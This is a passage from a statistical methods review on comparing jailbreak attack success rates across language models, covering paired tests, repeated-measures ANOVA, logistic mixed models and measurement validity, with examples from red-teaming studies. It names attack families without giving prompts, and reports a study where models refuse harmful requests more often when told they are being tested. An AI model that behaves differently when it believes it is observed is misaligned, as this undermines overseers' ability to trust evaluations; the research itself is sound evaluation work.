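The overlap of 42 is invented, but the published totals for each attack family limit what it could be. Under obfuscation, Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful responses to 30 of the 50 prompts and Phi-4-14B to 31, so they must have failed on at least 11 of the same prompts. The same reasoning across all five families puts the total overlap between 18 and 47, and McNemar's $z$ between 2.8 and 4.7. If the two models' failures were unrelated within each family, the expected overlap would be about 32, and $z$ would be about 3.4. That would be enough to pass Bonferroni's threshold, simply because both models comply far more often under hypothetical framing and obfuscation than under the other attacks. On the same assumption, the pair Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B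 would also pass, but the other three pairs that lost significance under Tukey's correction would not.

The formula for $z$ is an approximation that works poorly with few discordant prompts. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that uses exact coin-toss probabilities when there are fewer than 25 of them. For 35 against 8, the exact p-value is about 0.00004, close to the approximate one.

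### Several models and graded scores

Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to $k$ models. Write $C_j$ for the number of harmful responses from model $j$, $R_i$ for the number of models that gave a harmful response to prompt $i$, and $T$ for the total number of harmful responses. Then

$$Q=\frac{(k-1)\left(k\sum_j C_j^2-T^2\right)}{kT-\sum_i R_i^2}.$$

If the models are equally robust, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. Prompts that get the same label from every model do not affect Q. With two models, Q is the square of McNemar's $z$. Researchers usually follow a significant Q with McNemar tests on pairs of models, adjusting the p-values by Holm's or another method.

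For the seven models, the published totals are enough to calculate the numerator of Q but not the denominator, which depends on how many models failed on each prompt. But $\sum_i R_i^2$ is smallest when the harmful responses in each attack family are spread as evenly as possible over its 50 prompts, so Q must be at least 210, compared with 174 for the unpaired chi-square test. Both values are overwhelming evidence, but pairing would strengthen the result whatever the individual responses were.

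For graded scores, the usual paired test for two models is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It takes the difference in grades on each prompt, discards the zeros, ranks the remaining differences by size, and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. Ranking the differences assumes that a gap between grades 1 and 3 is larger than a gap between 4 and 5, which may not be true of harm. The test therefore still treats grades partly as numbers, which researchers often choose it to avoid. The sign test makes no assumption about the size of gaps because it counts only which model did worse on each prompt, but it therefore ignores how much worse.

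The Friedman test ranks three or more models within each prompt and compares their average ranks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used it on 38 models and 100 prompts, ranking the models by how much their responses varied. With yes/no labels and the standard correction for ties, the Friedman test is identical to Cochran's Q.

### Repeated-measures ANOVA

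ANOVA can also take shared prompts into account. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, treats each score as the sum of four terms:

$$s_{i,m}=\mu+\alpha_m+\delta_i+\gamma_{i,m},$$

where $s_{i,m}$ is model $m$'s score on question $i$, $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_m$ is the effect of the model, $\delta_i$ is the effect of the question on every model, and $\gamma_{i,m}$ is the residual. Repeated-measures ANOVA gives the question effects their own sum of squares, so they no longer count as noise. With $K$ models and $n$ questions, the test is

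$$F=\frac{MS_{\text{model}}}{MS_{\text{residual}}},$$

with $K-1$ and $(n-1)(K-1)$ degrees of freedom. For two models, F is the square of the paired t statistic, so the test agrees exactly with Miller's analysis. Pairwise contrasts can then use Tukey's method, with the residual mean square in place of the within-group one.

Mandujano Reyes first checked the false positive rate by simulating four equally good models on 400 questions, 2,000 times. Uncorrected pairwise tests produced at least one false positive in 19.2% of the runs. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%, and the repeated-measures F test gave 5.2%. Both methods kept the false positive rate near 5% when no models differed, but the simulation doesn't measure how well they detect real differences.

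Mandujano Reyes compared six open models of 6 to 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. The models were chosen to have similar accuracies, which ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. One-way ANOVA gave F = 2.90 (p = 0.013), while repeated-measures ANOVA on the same answers gave F = 4.45 (p = 0.0005). The paper's variance components imply that two models' scores on the same question had a correlation of about 0.35, so removing the question effects cut the error variance by about a third.

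Mandujano Reyes reports that pairing made little difference to the pairwise results, since five of the 15 pairs were significant at 0.05 with or without it, before any correction for multiple tests. After Bonferroni's or Holm's correction, three of the paired results remain significant, but only one unpaired result does, the difference between the most and least accurate models. The unpaired result comes from recalculating the tests from the published standard errors.

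A Friedman test gave a statistic of 22.2, which Mandujano Reyes presents as corroborating the ANOVA. But for yes/no scores the two statistics are linked by a formula:

$$Q=\frac{n(K-1)F}{n-1+F}.$$

Entering F = 4.45 gives 22.2. The tests had to agree, so the Friedman result is not separate evidence.

Mandujano Reyes also describes a mistake that would be easy to make in a jailbreak study. The first regression on these data included an effect for each question's subject but not for the question itself. Its standard error for a difference between two models was 0.0157, close to the unpaired value, because subjects explained only about 6% of the variance. Adding an effect for each question reduced the standard error to 0.0130. Attack families differ far more in difficulty than these subjects do, so accounting for family would recover more of the precision, but the analysis would still need an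 effect for each prompt.

Repeated-measures ANOVA also assumes sphericity, meaning that the difference between two models has the same variance for every pair. This is unlikely to hold exactly, because related models agree more often than unrelated ones. In the MMLU-Pro data, the paired standard error ranges from 0.0113 for Yi-6B and its chat version to 0.0140 for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-v0.1, so the largest variance is about 50% higher than the smallest. The Greenhouse-Geisser correction, the usual remedy for the F test, reduces both degrees of freedom. Even its most severe form would leave these six models significantly different, with p at about 0.035. For the pairwise contrasts, calculating a separate standard error for each pair is safer than pooling them. A jailbreak comparison may violate sphericity more severely, because two models that refuse almost everything will rarely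 disagree with each other, while either will often disagree with a model like Mistral-7B.

### Prompt noise and response noise

A model has an ASR of 50% if it always complies with half of the prompts and never with the rest, or if it complies with every prompt half of the time. With one response per prompt, the labels look the same in both cases and have a variance of 0.25. But the uncertainty in the ASR comes entirely from which prompts the researcher drew in the first case, and entirely from the randomness of generation in the second. Repeating each prompt and averaging the labels therefore makes the ASR more precise only in the second case.

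Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two sources of uncertainty. For a prompt $x$ and a random draw $\epsilon$ of the response,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A]=\mathrm{Var}_x\big[E_\epsilon[A]\big]+E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

The first term is prompt noise, which Wang calls data noise, and the second is response noise, or prediction noise. The same split applies to the paired difference $A-B$. Pairing removes the part of the prompt noise that the two models share, but not the response noise, because the two models' responses vary independently.

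Wang, a researcher at Meta, applied this to more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests such as coding and mathematics. For models of similar accuracy, the paired variance was usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy of one of them. An unpaired test would use about twice that variance, so two models typically have a correlation of around 0.5. If the same rule held for jailbreaks, the comparison of Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-14B would have a $z$ between about 3.7 and 4.3, depending on which model's rate is used for $p$. The hypothetical overlap of 42 gives a similar $z$.

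Wang also found that response noise was typically larger than the prompt noise left after pairing, which makes repeated sampling worthwhile. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison of two models with accuracies near 50% needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance at the 0.05 level. Either pairing or averaging many responses per question reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

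These figures all come from tests of correctness, and Wang did not adjust for clustering among related questions. Jailbreak data may differ. If a model always refuses some prompts and always complies with others, response noise will be small and repeated sampling will help much less. A researcher can check for this by sampling a few prompts several times before the full study. Once every prompt has several responses per model, the paired test should use the difference between the two models' average rates on each prompt, because counting each response as a new prompt would exaggerate the evidence.

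Some studies set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next word and largely removes response noise. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce the variance. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true/false questions. At temperature zero, chances above one half become 1 and those below become 0. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated sampling cannot reduce it. Wang saw a similar shift on CRUXEval, another coding test, where prompt noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and response noise at 0.8. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

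Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies paired analysis to safety behaviour. Before comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, Kaplan compares two independent samples from the same model. These should not differ, so any measured difference indicates how much noise the method produces. In tests of two open-weight models, most of the noise came from the models' own variability rather than from the judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

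### Paired tests in two safety studies

In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) asked whether models refuse more harmful requests when told they are being tested. They gave four models 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts, each in English and five Indian languages. Every prompt appeared under five conditions, ranging from no notice to a statement that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation. They used McNemar's test to compare those two extremes within each of the 24 combinations of model and language. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 13.8 points on average, and the increase was significant in 23 of the 24 after Holm's correction.

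The paired test compares the discordant counts, which are the numbers of prompts whose outcome changed in each direction. In Kannada, Gemma-3-27B refused ten prompts only with the test notice and none only without it. The difference was just five points, but because all ten changes went in the same direction, the exact p-value is 0.002 before correction. An unpaired test on the same totals would give about 0.016. For Sarvam-M in English, the difference was larger, at seven points, but the evidence was slightly weaker because the 22 changes split 18 to 4.

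Garg and colleagues then used Cochran's Q to compare all five conditions at once. The differences were significant in 23 of the 24 combinations for harmful prompts and in seven of the 24 for benign prompts. A permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the labels within each prompt, led to the same conclusion in all 48 cases. These tests compare conditions within a single model. To compare models, Garg and colleagues used a regression that groups the responses to each prompt. They have released all 47,880 labelled responses, so others could also run McNemar tests between the four models.

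Lalwani and Salam (2026), in *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, sent 80 messages describing unhealthy behaviour to six models under three system prompts (standing instructions from the developer): empty, supportive and strongly validating. GPT-4o graded the responses from 0 to 2 on six measures, four of which concerned safety. Lalwani and Salam averaged the safety scores across models to get one score for each message under each system prompt. The Friedman test was highly significant (chi-square of 77.0 on 2 degrees of freedom), and follow-up Wilcoxon tests showed that responses were less safe under the strongly validating prompt than under either of the others.

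A normality test on the scores determined whether each topic was analysed with repeated-measures ANOVA or the Friedman test. This practice is common, but a normality test is less likely to detect non-normal data in a small sample, where they do the most harm. It also led to ANOVA for two of the four topics and Friedman for the other two, which makes the topics harder to compare.

A more serious problem affects Lalwani and Salam's conclusions about the models. They tested each model separately and found a significant loss of safety in four of the six, and no significant pairwise difference for Claude or MiniMax, which they then describe as robust. But a significant result for one model and a non-significant result for another don't establish that the two models differ. Since all six received the same messages, Lalwani and Salam could have tested this directly by calculating how far each model's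 safety score fell on each message, then comparing those changes between two models with a paired test.

### When pairing isn't possible

If a developer publishes only a model's total score, outsiders can run only an unpaired test. Chandrahas had only total scores for nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant. Chandrahas treats three as an upper limit because, if the models' scores were positively correlated, a paired test would have found no more than three such gaps.

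A paired standard error is calculated for two models at a time, so publishing an error bar for each model doesn't solve the problem. The seven models would need 21 paired standard errors. Publishing the grid itself is simpler, and 1,750 zeros and ones with prompt identifiers make a very small file. Wang recommends that the people who run leaderboards release results for each question, ideally with several responses to each. Safety researchers may be reluctant to publish harmful prompts or responses, but a paired test needs only the labels.

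The paired test also requires that the models received identical prompts. If two developers draw separate samples from the same pool of prompts, the unpaired test is the right one, and Miller gives the formula for this case.

Models cannot be compared prompt by prompt when the attack adapts to its target, because they no longer receive the same prompts. Some automated attacks keep rewriting a request until the model complies. In conversations such as those that Hagendorff and colleagues studied, the attacker's next message depends on the target's last reply. A researcher can still pair the results by base request, using one outcome per request and model. But this compares combinations of model and attack, and a difference may mean only that the search for a successful wording went better against one model. Using the same set of optimised prompts for every model restores the pairing, but puts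 a model at a disadvantage if the attack developed those prompts against it.

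## The case for modelling each response with logistic regression

Across the 250 prompts in the seven-model data, Llama-3.2-3B's ASR is 10.8 points higher than Phi-4-14B's. That figure is the average of the differences in five attack families: 4 points for direct requests, −4 for roleplay, 50 for hypothetical framing, 6 for override and −2 for obfuscation. A paired test can show that the average difference is unlikely to be chance, but anyone choosing between the two models would also want to know that nearly all of it comes from hypothetical framing.

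To find that out, a researcher has to analyse the model and the attack together. ANOVA can handle several factors, but it adds their effects in percentage points, which works badly for yes/no labels. Logistic regression adds the effects in log-odds and uses the individual responses instead of averages.

### The trouble with adding percentages

Llama-3-8B's ASR is 11.9 points below the seven-model average of 29.1%, and direct requests succeed 21.4 points less often than the average attack. If the two effects add up, Llama-3-8B should comply with 29.1 − 11.9 − 21.4 = −4.2% of direct requests, but the real figure is 0%. An ANOVA can correct the prediction with an interaction term, which lets the effect of the attack differ between models. But part of that interaction would exist only because rates can't go below zero. Confidence intervals can also include impossible values. *Mirror symmetry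 and aging*, a psychology paper, gives the example of a 90% accuracy rate with an interval from 65% to 115%.

The variance of a label also depends on the rate. This had little effect on the one-way ANOVA, but when the data are split by attack family, the 35 rates range from 0% to 94%, and a single pooled variance is wrong for most of them.

*A psychology researcher asks* (2011), a letter on a statistics blog, describes psychologists' then-recent shift from ANOVA to logistic mixed models and attributes it mainly to Jaeger's article *Categorical Data Analysis* (2008). Jaeger showed that ANOVA can give spurious results for categorical outcomes such as right or wrong answers, even after the arcsine-square-root transformation that researchers used to even out the variances of proportions.

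Jaeger recommended logistic regression with random effects, because ordinary logistic regression can't account for repeated use of the same people or test items. *Examples of mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* (2008) recommends a similar approach for crossed experiments, in which every participant responds to every item. Jailbreak comparisons usually have this structure, with models as the participants and prompts as the items.

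As shown earlier, ANOVA and the chi-square test still give nearly the same result for one factor in a large, balanced study. Jaeger's case for logistic regression is much stronger when a study has several factors and some rates are close to 0% or 100%.

### The regression, term by term

If $p$ is the probability of a harmful response, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the logit, or log-odds, is the natural logarithm of the odds. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 82% has about 1.5, and 2% has about −3.9. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so any sum of effects converts back to a rate between 0% and 100%.

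Let $y_{ij}$ be the label for model $j$ on prompt $i$, and let $a$ be the attack family that prompt $i$ belongs to. The logistic mixed model is

$$\operatorname{logit}P(y_{ij}=1\mid u_i)=\mu+\alpha_j+\beta_a+\gamma_{ja}+u_i,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The intercept $\mu$ is the average log-odds over all models and attacks. The model effect $\alpha_j$ is how far model $j$ lies above or below that average, and the attack effect $\beta_a$ is how far attack family $a$ does. The interaction $\gamma_{ja}$ allows a model to be weaker or stronger against one family than its overall record would predict. The random prompt effect $u_i$ raises or lowers the log-odds for every model on prompt $i$. The regression treats the prompts as a sample from a larger population and estimates $\sigma$, the spread of their effects.

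The prompt effect is also how the regression accounts for shared prompts. Once $u_i$ is known, the seven labels for a prompt are independent. But nobody observes $u_i$, so the software averages over all its possible values. With $p_{ij}(u)$ for the probability in the formula above and $\phi$ for the normal density, the likelihood is

$$L=\prod_i\int\prod_j p_{ij}(u)^{y_{ij}}\,[1-p_{ij}(u)]^{1-y_{ij}}\;\phi(u;0,\sigma^2)\,du.$$

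The software searches for the parameter values that maximize $L$. To test a term, a researcher fits the regression with and without it and compares the two likelihoods. For seven models and five attack families, the interaction test has 6 × 4 = 24 degrees of freedom.

### Interactions and the choice of scale

Under hypothetical framing, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 82% of prompts and Phi-4-14B with 32%, an odds ratio of about 9.7. Under obfuscation, the rates were 60% and 62%, an odds ratio of about 0.92. If there were no interaction, the two odds ratios would differ only by chance. Ignoring prompt effects, their logs differ by 2.35 with a standard error of 0.63, so $z$ is 3.7. This is an extreme case, but the difference remains significant even after a Bonferroni correction for all 210 ways of choosing two of the seven models and two of the five families.

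Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. Suppose model A complies with 4% of prompts under one attack and 40% under another, while model B complies with 20% and 80%. The gap is 16 points under the first attack and 40 points under the second, so there is an interaction in percentage points. But model B's odds of complying are six times model A's under both attacks, so there is no interaction on the log-odds scale. Conversely, the gaps between 2% and 12% and between 45% and 55% are both ten points, but the odds ratios are 6.7 and 1.5.

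The seven-model data contain a case similar to the first one. Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B are 48 percentage points apart under roleplay and 32 apart under override, but the odds ratio rises from 10.0 to 13.5. A paper could use the same four rates to report that the gap shrinks under override, measured in percentage points, or that it grows slightly, measured by the odds ratio.

A true reversal, where model A is worse than model B under one attack and better under another, holds whether the scores are in percentages, odds or log-odds. Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-14B swap places under obfuscation, but only by one prompt in 50, which is no evidence of a true reversal.

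Which scale is better depends on the purpose. The number of extra harmful responses that users would receive depends on the difference in percentage points. Log-odds are convenient because they rule out predicted rates below 0% or above 100%, but the effects of models and attacks may not be additive on that scale.

### Marginal means and adjusted contrasts

A regression with an interaction between model and attack does not give a single number for each model, so researchers calculate estimated marginal means. They average the regression's predictions for a model across the attacks, usually weighting each attack equally. A contrast is the difference between two models' means, and it is adjusted because both means are calculated over the same mix of conditions.

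Averaging rates can rank the models differently from averaging log-odds, and much of the common software averages log-odds by default. The table compares three of the seven models on roleplay, hypothetical framing and obfuscation, the only attack families in which none of the seven has a rate of zero. The comparison again omits prompt effects.

| Model | Roleplay | Hypothetical | Obfuscation | Average of the rates | Average of the log-odds, as a rate |
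|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2% | 82% | 60% | 48.0% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 66% | 62% | 44.7% | 37.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 14% | 56% | 56% | 42.0% | 39.1% |

Llama-3.2-3B is the weakest of the three models by average rate and Gemma2-9B the strongest, but the order is reversed by average log-odds. The difference between 2% and 14% under roleplay is six prompts, but in log-odds it is larger than the difference between 82% and 56%. Averaging the rates makes more sense for a claim about how often models comply. A paper that reports marginal means should state which average it used.

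Adjusting for other variables can also reverse a raw comparison. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how the instructions given to an automated attacker affect its success. They used 45 sets of instructions against five open-weight models and analysed 20,812 responses. Long instructions had a higher raw success rate (19.2%) than short ones (18.0%). But short instructions were more successful in their mixed model, which also includes how specific the instructions were and whether they contained examples or definitions of harm (p < 0.0001). The model compares long and short instructions with these other features held constant, which the raw rates do not, so its result depends on which features it includes.

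### Two studies with images and text

Two of the clearest applications of logistic regression to jailbreaks come from Appen, a company that supplies training data and human ratings. For the first, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 people wrote 363 pairs of harmful prompts, one in each pair using only text and the other combining text with an image. Van Doren and Ford sent all 726 prompts to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus, and 17 annotators gave the 2,904 responses a total of 47,408 ratings on a five-point harm scale. The ASR was about 62% for Pixtral, 39% for Qwen, 19% for GPT-4o and 11% for Claude.

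Van Doren and Ford fitted a logistic mixed model with random effects for annotators and prompts. They found significant differences between models, and slightly more success with text-only prompts than with prompts that included images. Their results section gives no coefficients or prompt variance, so readers can't tell how large the adjusted differences were. The small overall effect of images also obscures an interaction between prompt type and model. In the rates that *Same Model, Different Weakness* later published for these models, text-only prompts did 22 points better than image prompts against GPT-4o but 13 to 14 points worse against Qwen VL Plus.

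The second application is that later study, for which translators put the same 363 scenarios into Mexican Spanish. The researchers tested four newer models on both language versions, with and without images. Nine native speakers of each language rated the responses in their own language, giving 52,272 ratings of 5,808 responses. Any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack. The regression included the model, the language, the use of images and all their interactions, as well as the type of attack and harm. It also had random effects for scenarios and raters. The table gives the odds ratios for four pairs of models, where a value above 1 means the first model was easier to jailbreak.

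| Pair | English | Spanish | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.0 | 6.1 | 11.6 |
| Qwen Omni and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.98 | 1.4 |
| Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni | 3.7 | 0.78 | 1.7 |

Pixtral Large was easier to jailbreak than Qwen Omni in English and harder in Spanish, so the overall odds ratio of 1.7 is wrong for both languages. The raw rates show the same reversal (50.5% against 31.2% in English, 32.0% against 35.6% in Spanish). The cause is less certain because each panel rated only one language, so a difference between languages may partly be a difference between panels. *Same Model, Different Weakness* correctly argues that general leniency in one panel couldn't reverse a ranking. But a panel could still be more lenient towards one model's style of answer, and a random effect for raters wouldn't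 remove that bias.

The prompt effects had a standard deviation of 1.74 in log-odds, compared with about 1.2 for the four models' overall effects. A model with a 20% chance of complying with an average prompt would have a 59% chance on a prompt one standard deviation easier to exploit, and a 4% chance on one a standard deviation harder. An overall ASR therefore depends heavily on which prompts the researchers wrote.

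### Why the odds ratios are larger than the raw rates imply

The odds ratio of 11.6 compares Pixtral Large, which had an observed ASR of 41.2%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had one of 11.3%. Those two rates alone give an odds ratio of 5.5. Both odds ratios are correct, because 11.6 compares the models on the same prompt and 5.5 compares their averages over all prompts.

The odds ratio on each prompt can differ from the odds ratio over all prompts. Suppose half of the prompts are hard, and on these model A complies 10% of the time and model B 50%. On the other half, A complies 50% of the time and B 90%. The odds ratio is 9 on every prompt, but over all prompts A's rate is 30% and B's is 70%, which gives an odds ratio of 5.4. Because the logit is nonlinear, averaging the rates before computing the odds ratio gives a different answer from computing it prompt by prompt. Both models got the same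 prompts, so the difference isn't due to bias.

The gap between the two odds ratios grows with the spread of the prompt effects. A standard approximation is

$$\beta_{\text{averaged}}\approx\frac{\beta_{\text{same prompt}}}{\sqrt{1+0.346\,\sigma^2}}.$$

With $\sigma=1.74$ the divisor is 1.43. The log of 11.6 is 2.45, and dividing it by 1.43 gives 1.71, or an odds ratio of 5.5. This matches the raw figure partly by luck, because the formula is approximate and the calculation ignores the spread among raters.

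McNemar's test also has a same-prompt odds ratio, $b/c$, the ratio of the two discordant counts. In the hypothetical overlap between Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-14B, it is 35/8, or 4.4. The odds ratio from their overall rates of 30.8% and 20.0% is 1.8. A reader who saw 4.4 in one paper and 1.8 in another might think the studies disagreed.

Researchers who want the averaged version directly can use generalised estimating equations (GEE). The formula for the log-odds is the same as before but without $u_i$, so its coefficients describe rates over the whole set of prompts. To account for shared prompts, the researcher guesses how labels for the same prompt correlate, and GEE calculates standard errors from how far each prompt's labels, taken together, depart from the predictions. If the formula for the rates is right and there are many prompts, the results are reliable even when the guess is wrong.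 With fewer than about 40 or 50 prompts, the standard errors tend to be too small.

GEE suits ranking models by overall ASR. It doesn't assume a distribution for the prompt effects, but it also doesn't estimate how much prompts vary and can't predict the result for a particular prompt. A mixed model can do both, and averaging its predicted probabilities over the prompt effects gives overall rates as well. The same differences are usually significant under both methods, because the mixed model's larger coefficients come with larger standard errors.

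### Sharing information between groups

In a hierarchical Bayesian regression, the researcher states a prior, a distribution of plausible values for each parameter, and then uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a framework of this kind in *HiBayES*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They argue that evaluation data are naturally hierarchical, with repeated responses inside questions, questions inside topics and topics inside broader domains, and that ordinary tests do not account for this structure.

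The main attraction of hierarchical regression is partial pooling, which moves estimates for small groups towards the average of similar groups. Suppose, as a simplification, that a researcher expects a harmful response rate of about 20% and gives this expectation the weight of ten responses. A model with no harmful responses in ten then gets an estimate of 2/20, or 10%, instead of zero. With no harmful responses in 50, the estimate is 2/60, or 3.3%. In a hierarchical regression, the other groups' data help to determine both the expected rate and its weight.

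The first example in *HiBayES* uses a large dataset, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The regression estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, with 95% intervals only two to five points wide. The simple average over all questions is closer to the reasoning accuracy because that domain has more questions, while the hierarchical estimate is midway between the two accuracies.

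Coding and reasoning questions don't form pairs, so the two domains can be compared with Welch's unpaired t test, which accepts groups of any size. Luettgau and colleagues make the conventional approach look worse than it is by considering a paired t test instead, which they say would need padded or discarded data because the domains differ in size.

Their small-sample example is closer to the situation where pooling might help. Four models (o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview) attempt tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, at several levels of reasoning effort. Long reasoning is expensive, so the data are limited to ten attempts per task. A rate from ten attempts can have a standard error of 16 percentage points, which is a reason to consider borrowing information from other tasks and models.

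But with so little data, the prior matters a great deal. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the spread between domains puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 in log-odds, but the two domains turned out to be 1.8 apart. The thousands of responses in that example easily overrode the prior. With only ten responses per domain and a spread of 0.1, the regression would move the estimate for a domain with a rate near 50% about 98% of the way to the common average. The attack families in the seven-model data are up to 3.0 apart in log-odds, so a prior like this would be a poor choice for a small jailbreak study. *Same Model, Different Weakness* used a much wider prior.

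Luettgau and colleagues also say that a hierarchical regression needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Pooling pulls extreme estimates towards their mean, which reduces false positives, but it doesn't hold the family-wise error rate at 5%. It also protects only effects that share a common distribution. If the regression pools prompts but gives each language model a separate, wide prior, comparisons between the models get very little protection.

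Their rule for equivalence is riskier, because it treats two models as equivalent whenever one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose one model has 50 harmful responses in 250, with an interval of about 15% to 25%, and another has 2 in 10, with an interval of about 5% to 50%. They would count as equivalent under this rule, although the second model might be twice as easy to jailbreak. The posterior distribution of the difference would show this uncertainty directly.

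Not all toolmakers have done the same. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the evalstats toolkit, keeps to frequentist methods, though it acknowledges that one of its recommendations for confidence intervals is evidence for Bayesian methods. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a hierarchical analysis to check whether ending an evaluation early changes its result. It pairs each question's scores from the full and shortened runs, then pools the differences across experiments.

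### When a model never fails

Six of the 35 combinations of model and attack in the seven-model data have no harmful responses. The log-odds of 0% are minus infinity, so a regression with a full interaction has no finite best estimate for those cells, a problem known as separation. Some software stops with a warning, but some reports a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error, which can make an obvious difference look non-significant.

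*The effects of semantic similarity on Mandarin speakers' referential expressions* reports a language experiment that had the same problem. One type of response never occurred in one condition, so the researchers switched to a Bayesian mixed model. A weak prior keeps the estimate finite. Firth's correction, which adds a small penalty to the likelihood, has a similar effect without a full Bayesian analysis.

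Neither the prior nor the penalty adds information to the data. A true rate of 1% would produce no harmful responses in 50 prompts about 61% of the time, and a rate of 0.1% would do so about 95% of the time. The data barely distinguish the two rates, yet they are 2.3 apart in log-odds, so the prior or penalty largely determines the coefficient. Converting the results back to rates makes the problem much less serious, because the two rates differ by less than one percentage point.

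Near-separation is common in safety work because some models hardly ever fail. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, simulated conversations between six models and users in distress, some of whom also held delusions. Under delusional framing, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, while the other four did so in 41% to 61%. With Claude as the reference, those four all had coefficients above 4.3, or odds ratios above 70. The difference is real, but the exact size of these ratios depends on Claude's few failures.

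### Fitting and specifying the regression

The integral in the likelihood has no exact solution, so the software approximates it, and the search for the best parameters sometimes fails. Bayesian software instead draws samples from the posterior, usually in four separate chains. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking that the statistic $\hat R$ is close to 1, which indicates that the chains agree, and that there are few or no divergences, which are signs that the sampler has missed part of the distribution.

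Failures are more likely when the regression is complicated. The formula above assumes that a difficult prompt is equally difficult for every model, apart from the effect of its attack family. A more realistic version would let a prompt's difficulty vary by model. With seven models, that version has 28 variances and covariances, far too many to estimate reliably from one yes/no label per cell. A researcher may have to collect repeated responses or settle for the simpler version.

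Logistic regression can make results look too certain if it has no random effect for each response. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, nine people rated every response, but the regression leaves out this effect, so it treats the nine ratings of one response as nearly independent evidence. The 95% interval for the odds ratio between Pixtral Large and Claude is only 10.7 to 12.6, and adding the effect would probably widen it considerably. The difference between these two models is large enough to remain clear, but smaller differences may not be.

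Feffer and colleagues face a related limit because they used five templates, each of which fixed whether the instructions contained examples or definitions of harm. Their evidence on examples therefore comes from five pieces of text, however many responses they collected. They acknowledge that other differences between the templates may explain part of the effect.

Defenders of mixed models reply that simpler tests make the same assumptions without showing them. A chi-square test on all 52,272 ratings would not account for raters, prompts or responses. With a model formula, critics can at least identify the missing term. Researchers can also commit to a formula before they see the results and publish any alternatives they tried.

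Coefficients in log-odds remain hard to interpret. Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change of target model multiplies the odds of success by about 1.31, which would raise a success rate of 50% to 57%, or a rate of 5% to 6.5%. Readers can't tell which applies unless the paper also gives the rates, so a table of predicted rates by model and attack, with intervals, is more useful to most readers than the coefficients.

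## The case for checking the measurement before testing

ANOVA, paired tests and regression all assume the judge's labels are correct. If the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another, or if two ASRs count different things, these methods can return a very small p-value for a difference unrelated to robustness. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that this happens often in jailbreak papers, and that researchers should establish what each ASR measures before comparing them. They liken such comparisons to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, which would be invalid however many patients took part.

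### What an ASR estimates

An observed ASR is an estimate, and statisticians call the quantity behind it the estimand. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, three choices determine it. The success criterion $s$ defines which responses to a request count as harmful. The distribution $\mathcal D$ describes the requests that the claim is about. The conditions cover the rest of the set-up, such as what the attacker knows, how many attempts the attacker gets and how the model generates text. With one attempt per request, the estimand is

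$$\alpha=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal D}\big[s(R,P)=1\big],$$

where $P$ is a base request from $\mathcal D$ and $R$ is the model's response under those conditions.

Researchers can't observe $\alpha$ directly, so they use a judge in place of $s$ and a list of prompts in place of $\mathcal D$. Two ASRs therefore support a claim about relative safety only if they meet two conditions. The two estimands must be worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and each ASR must measure its own estimand accurately, which they call measurement validity. Significance tests account only for random variation in which prompts and responses were sampled.

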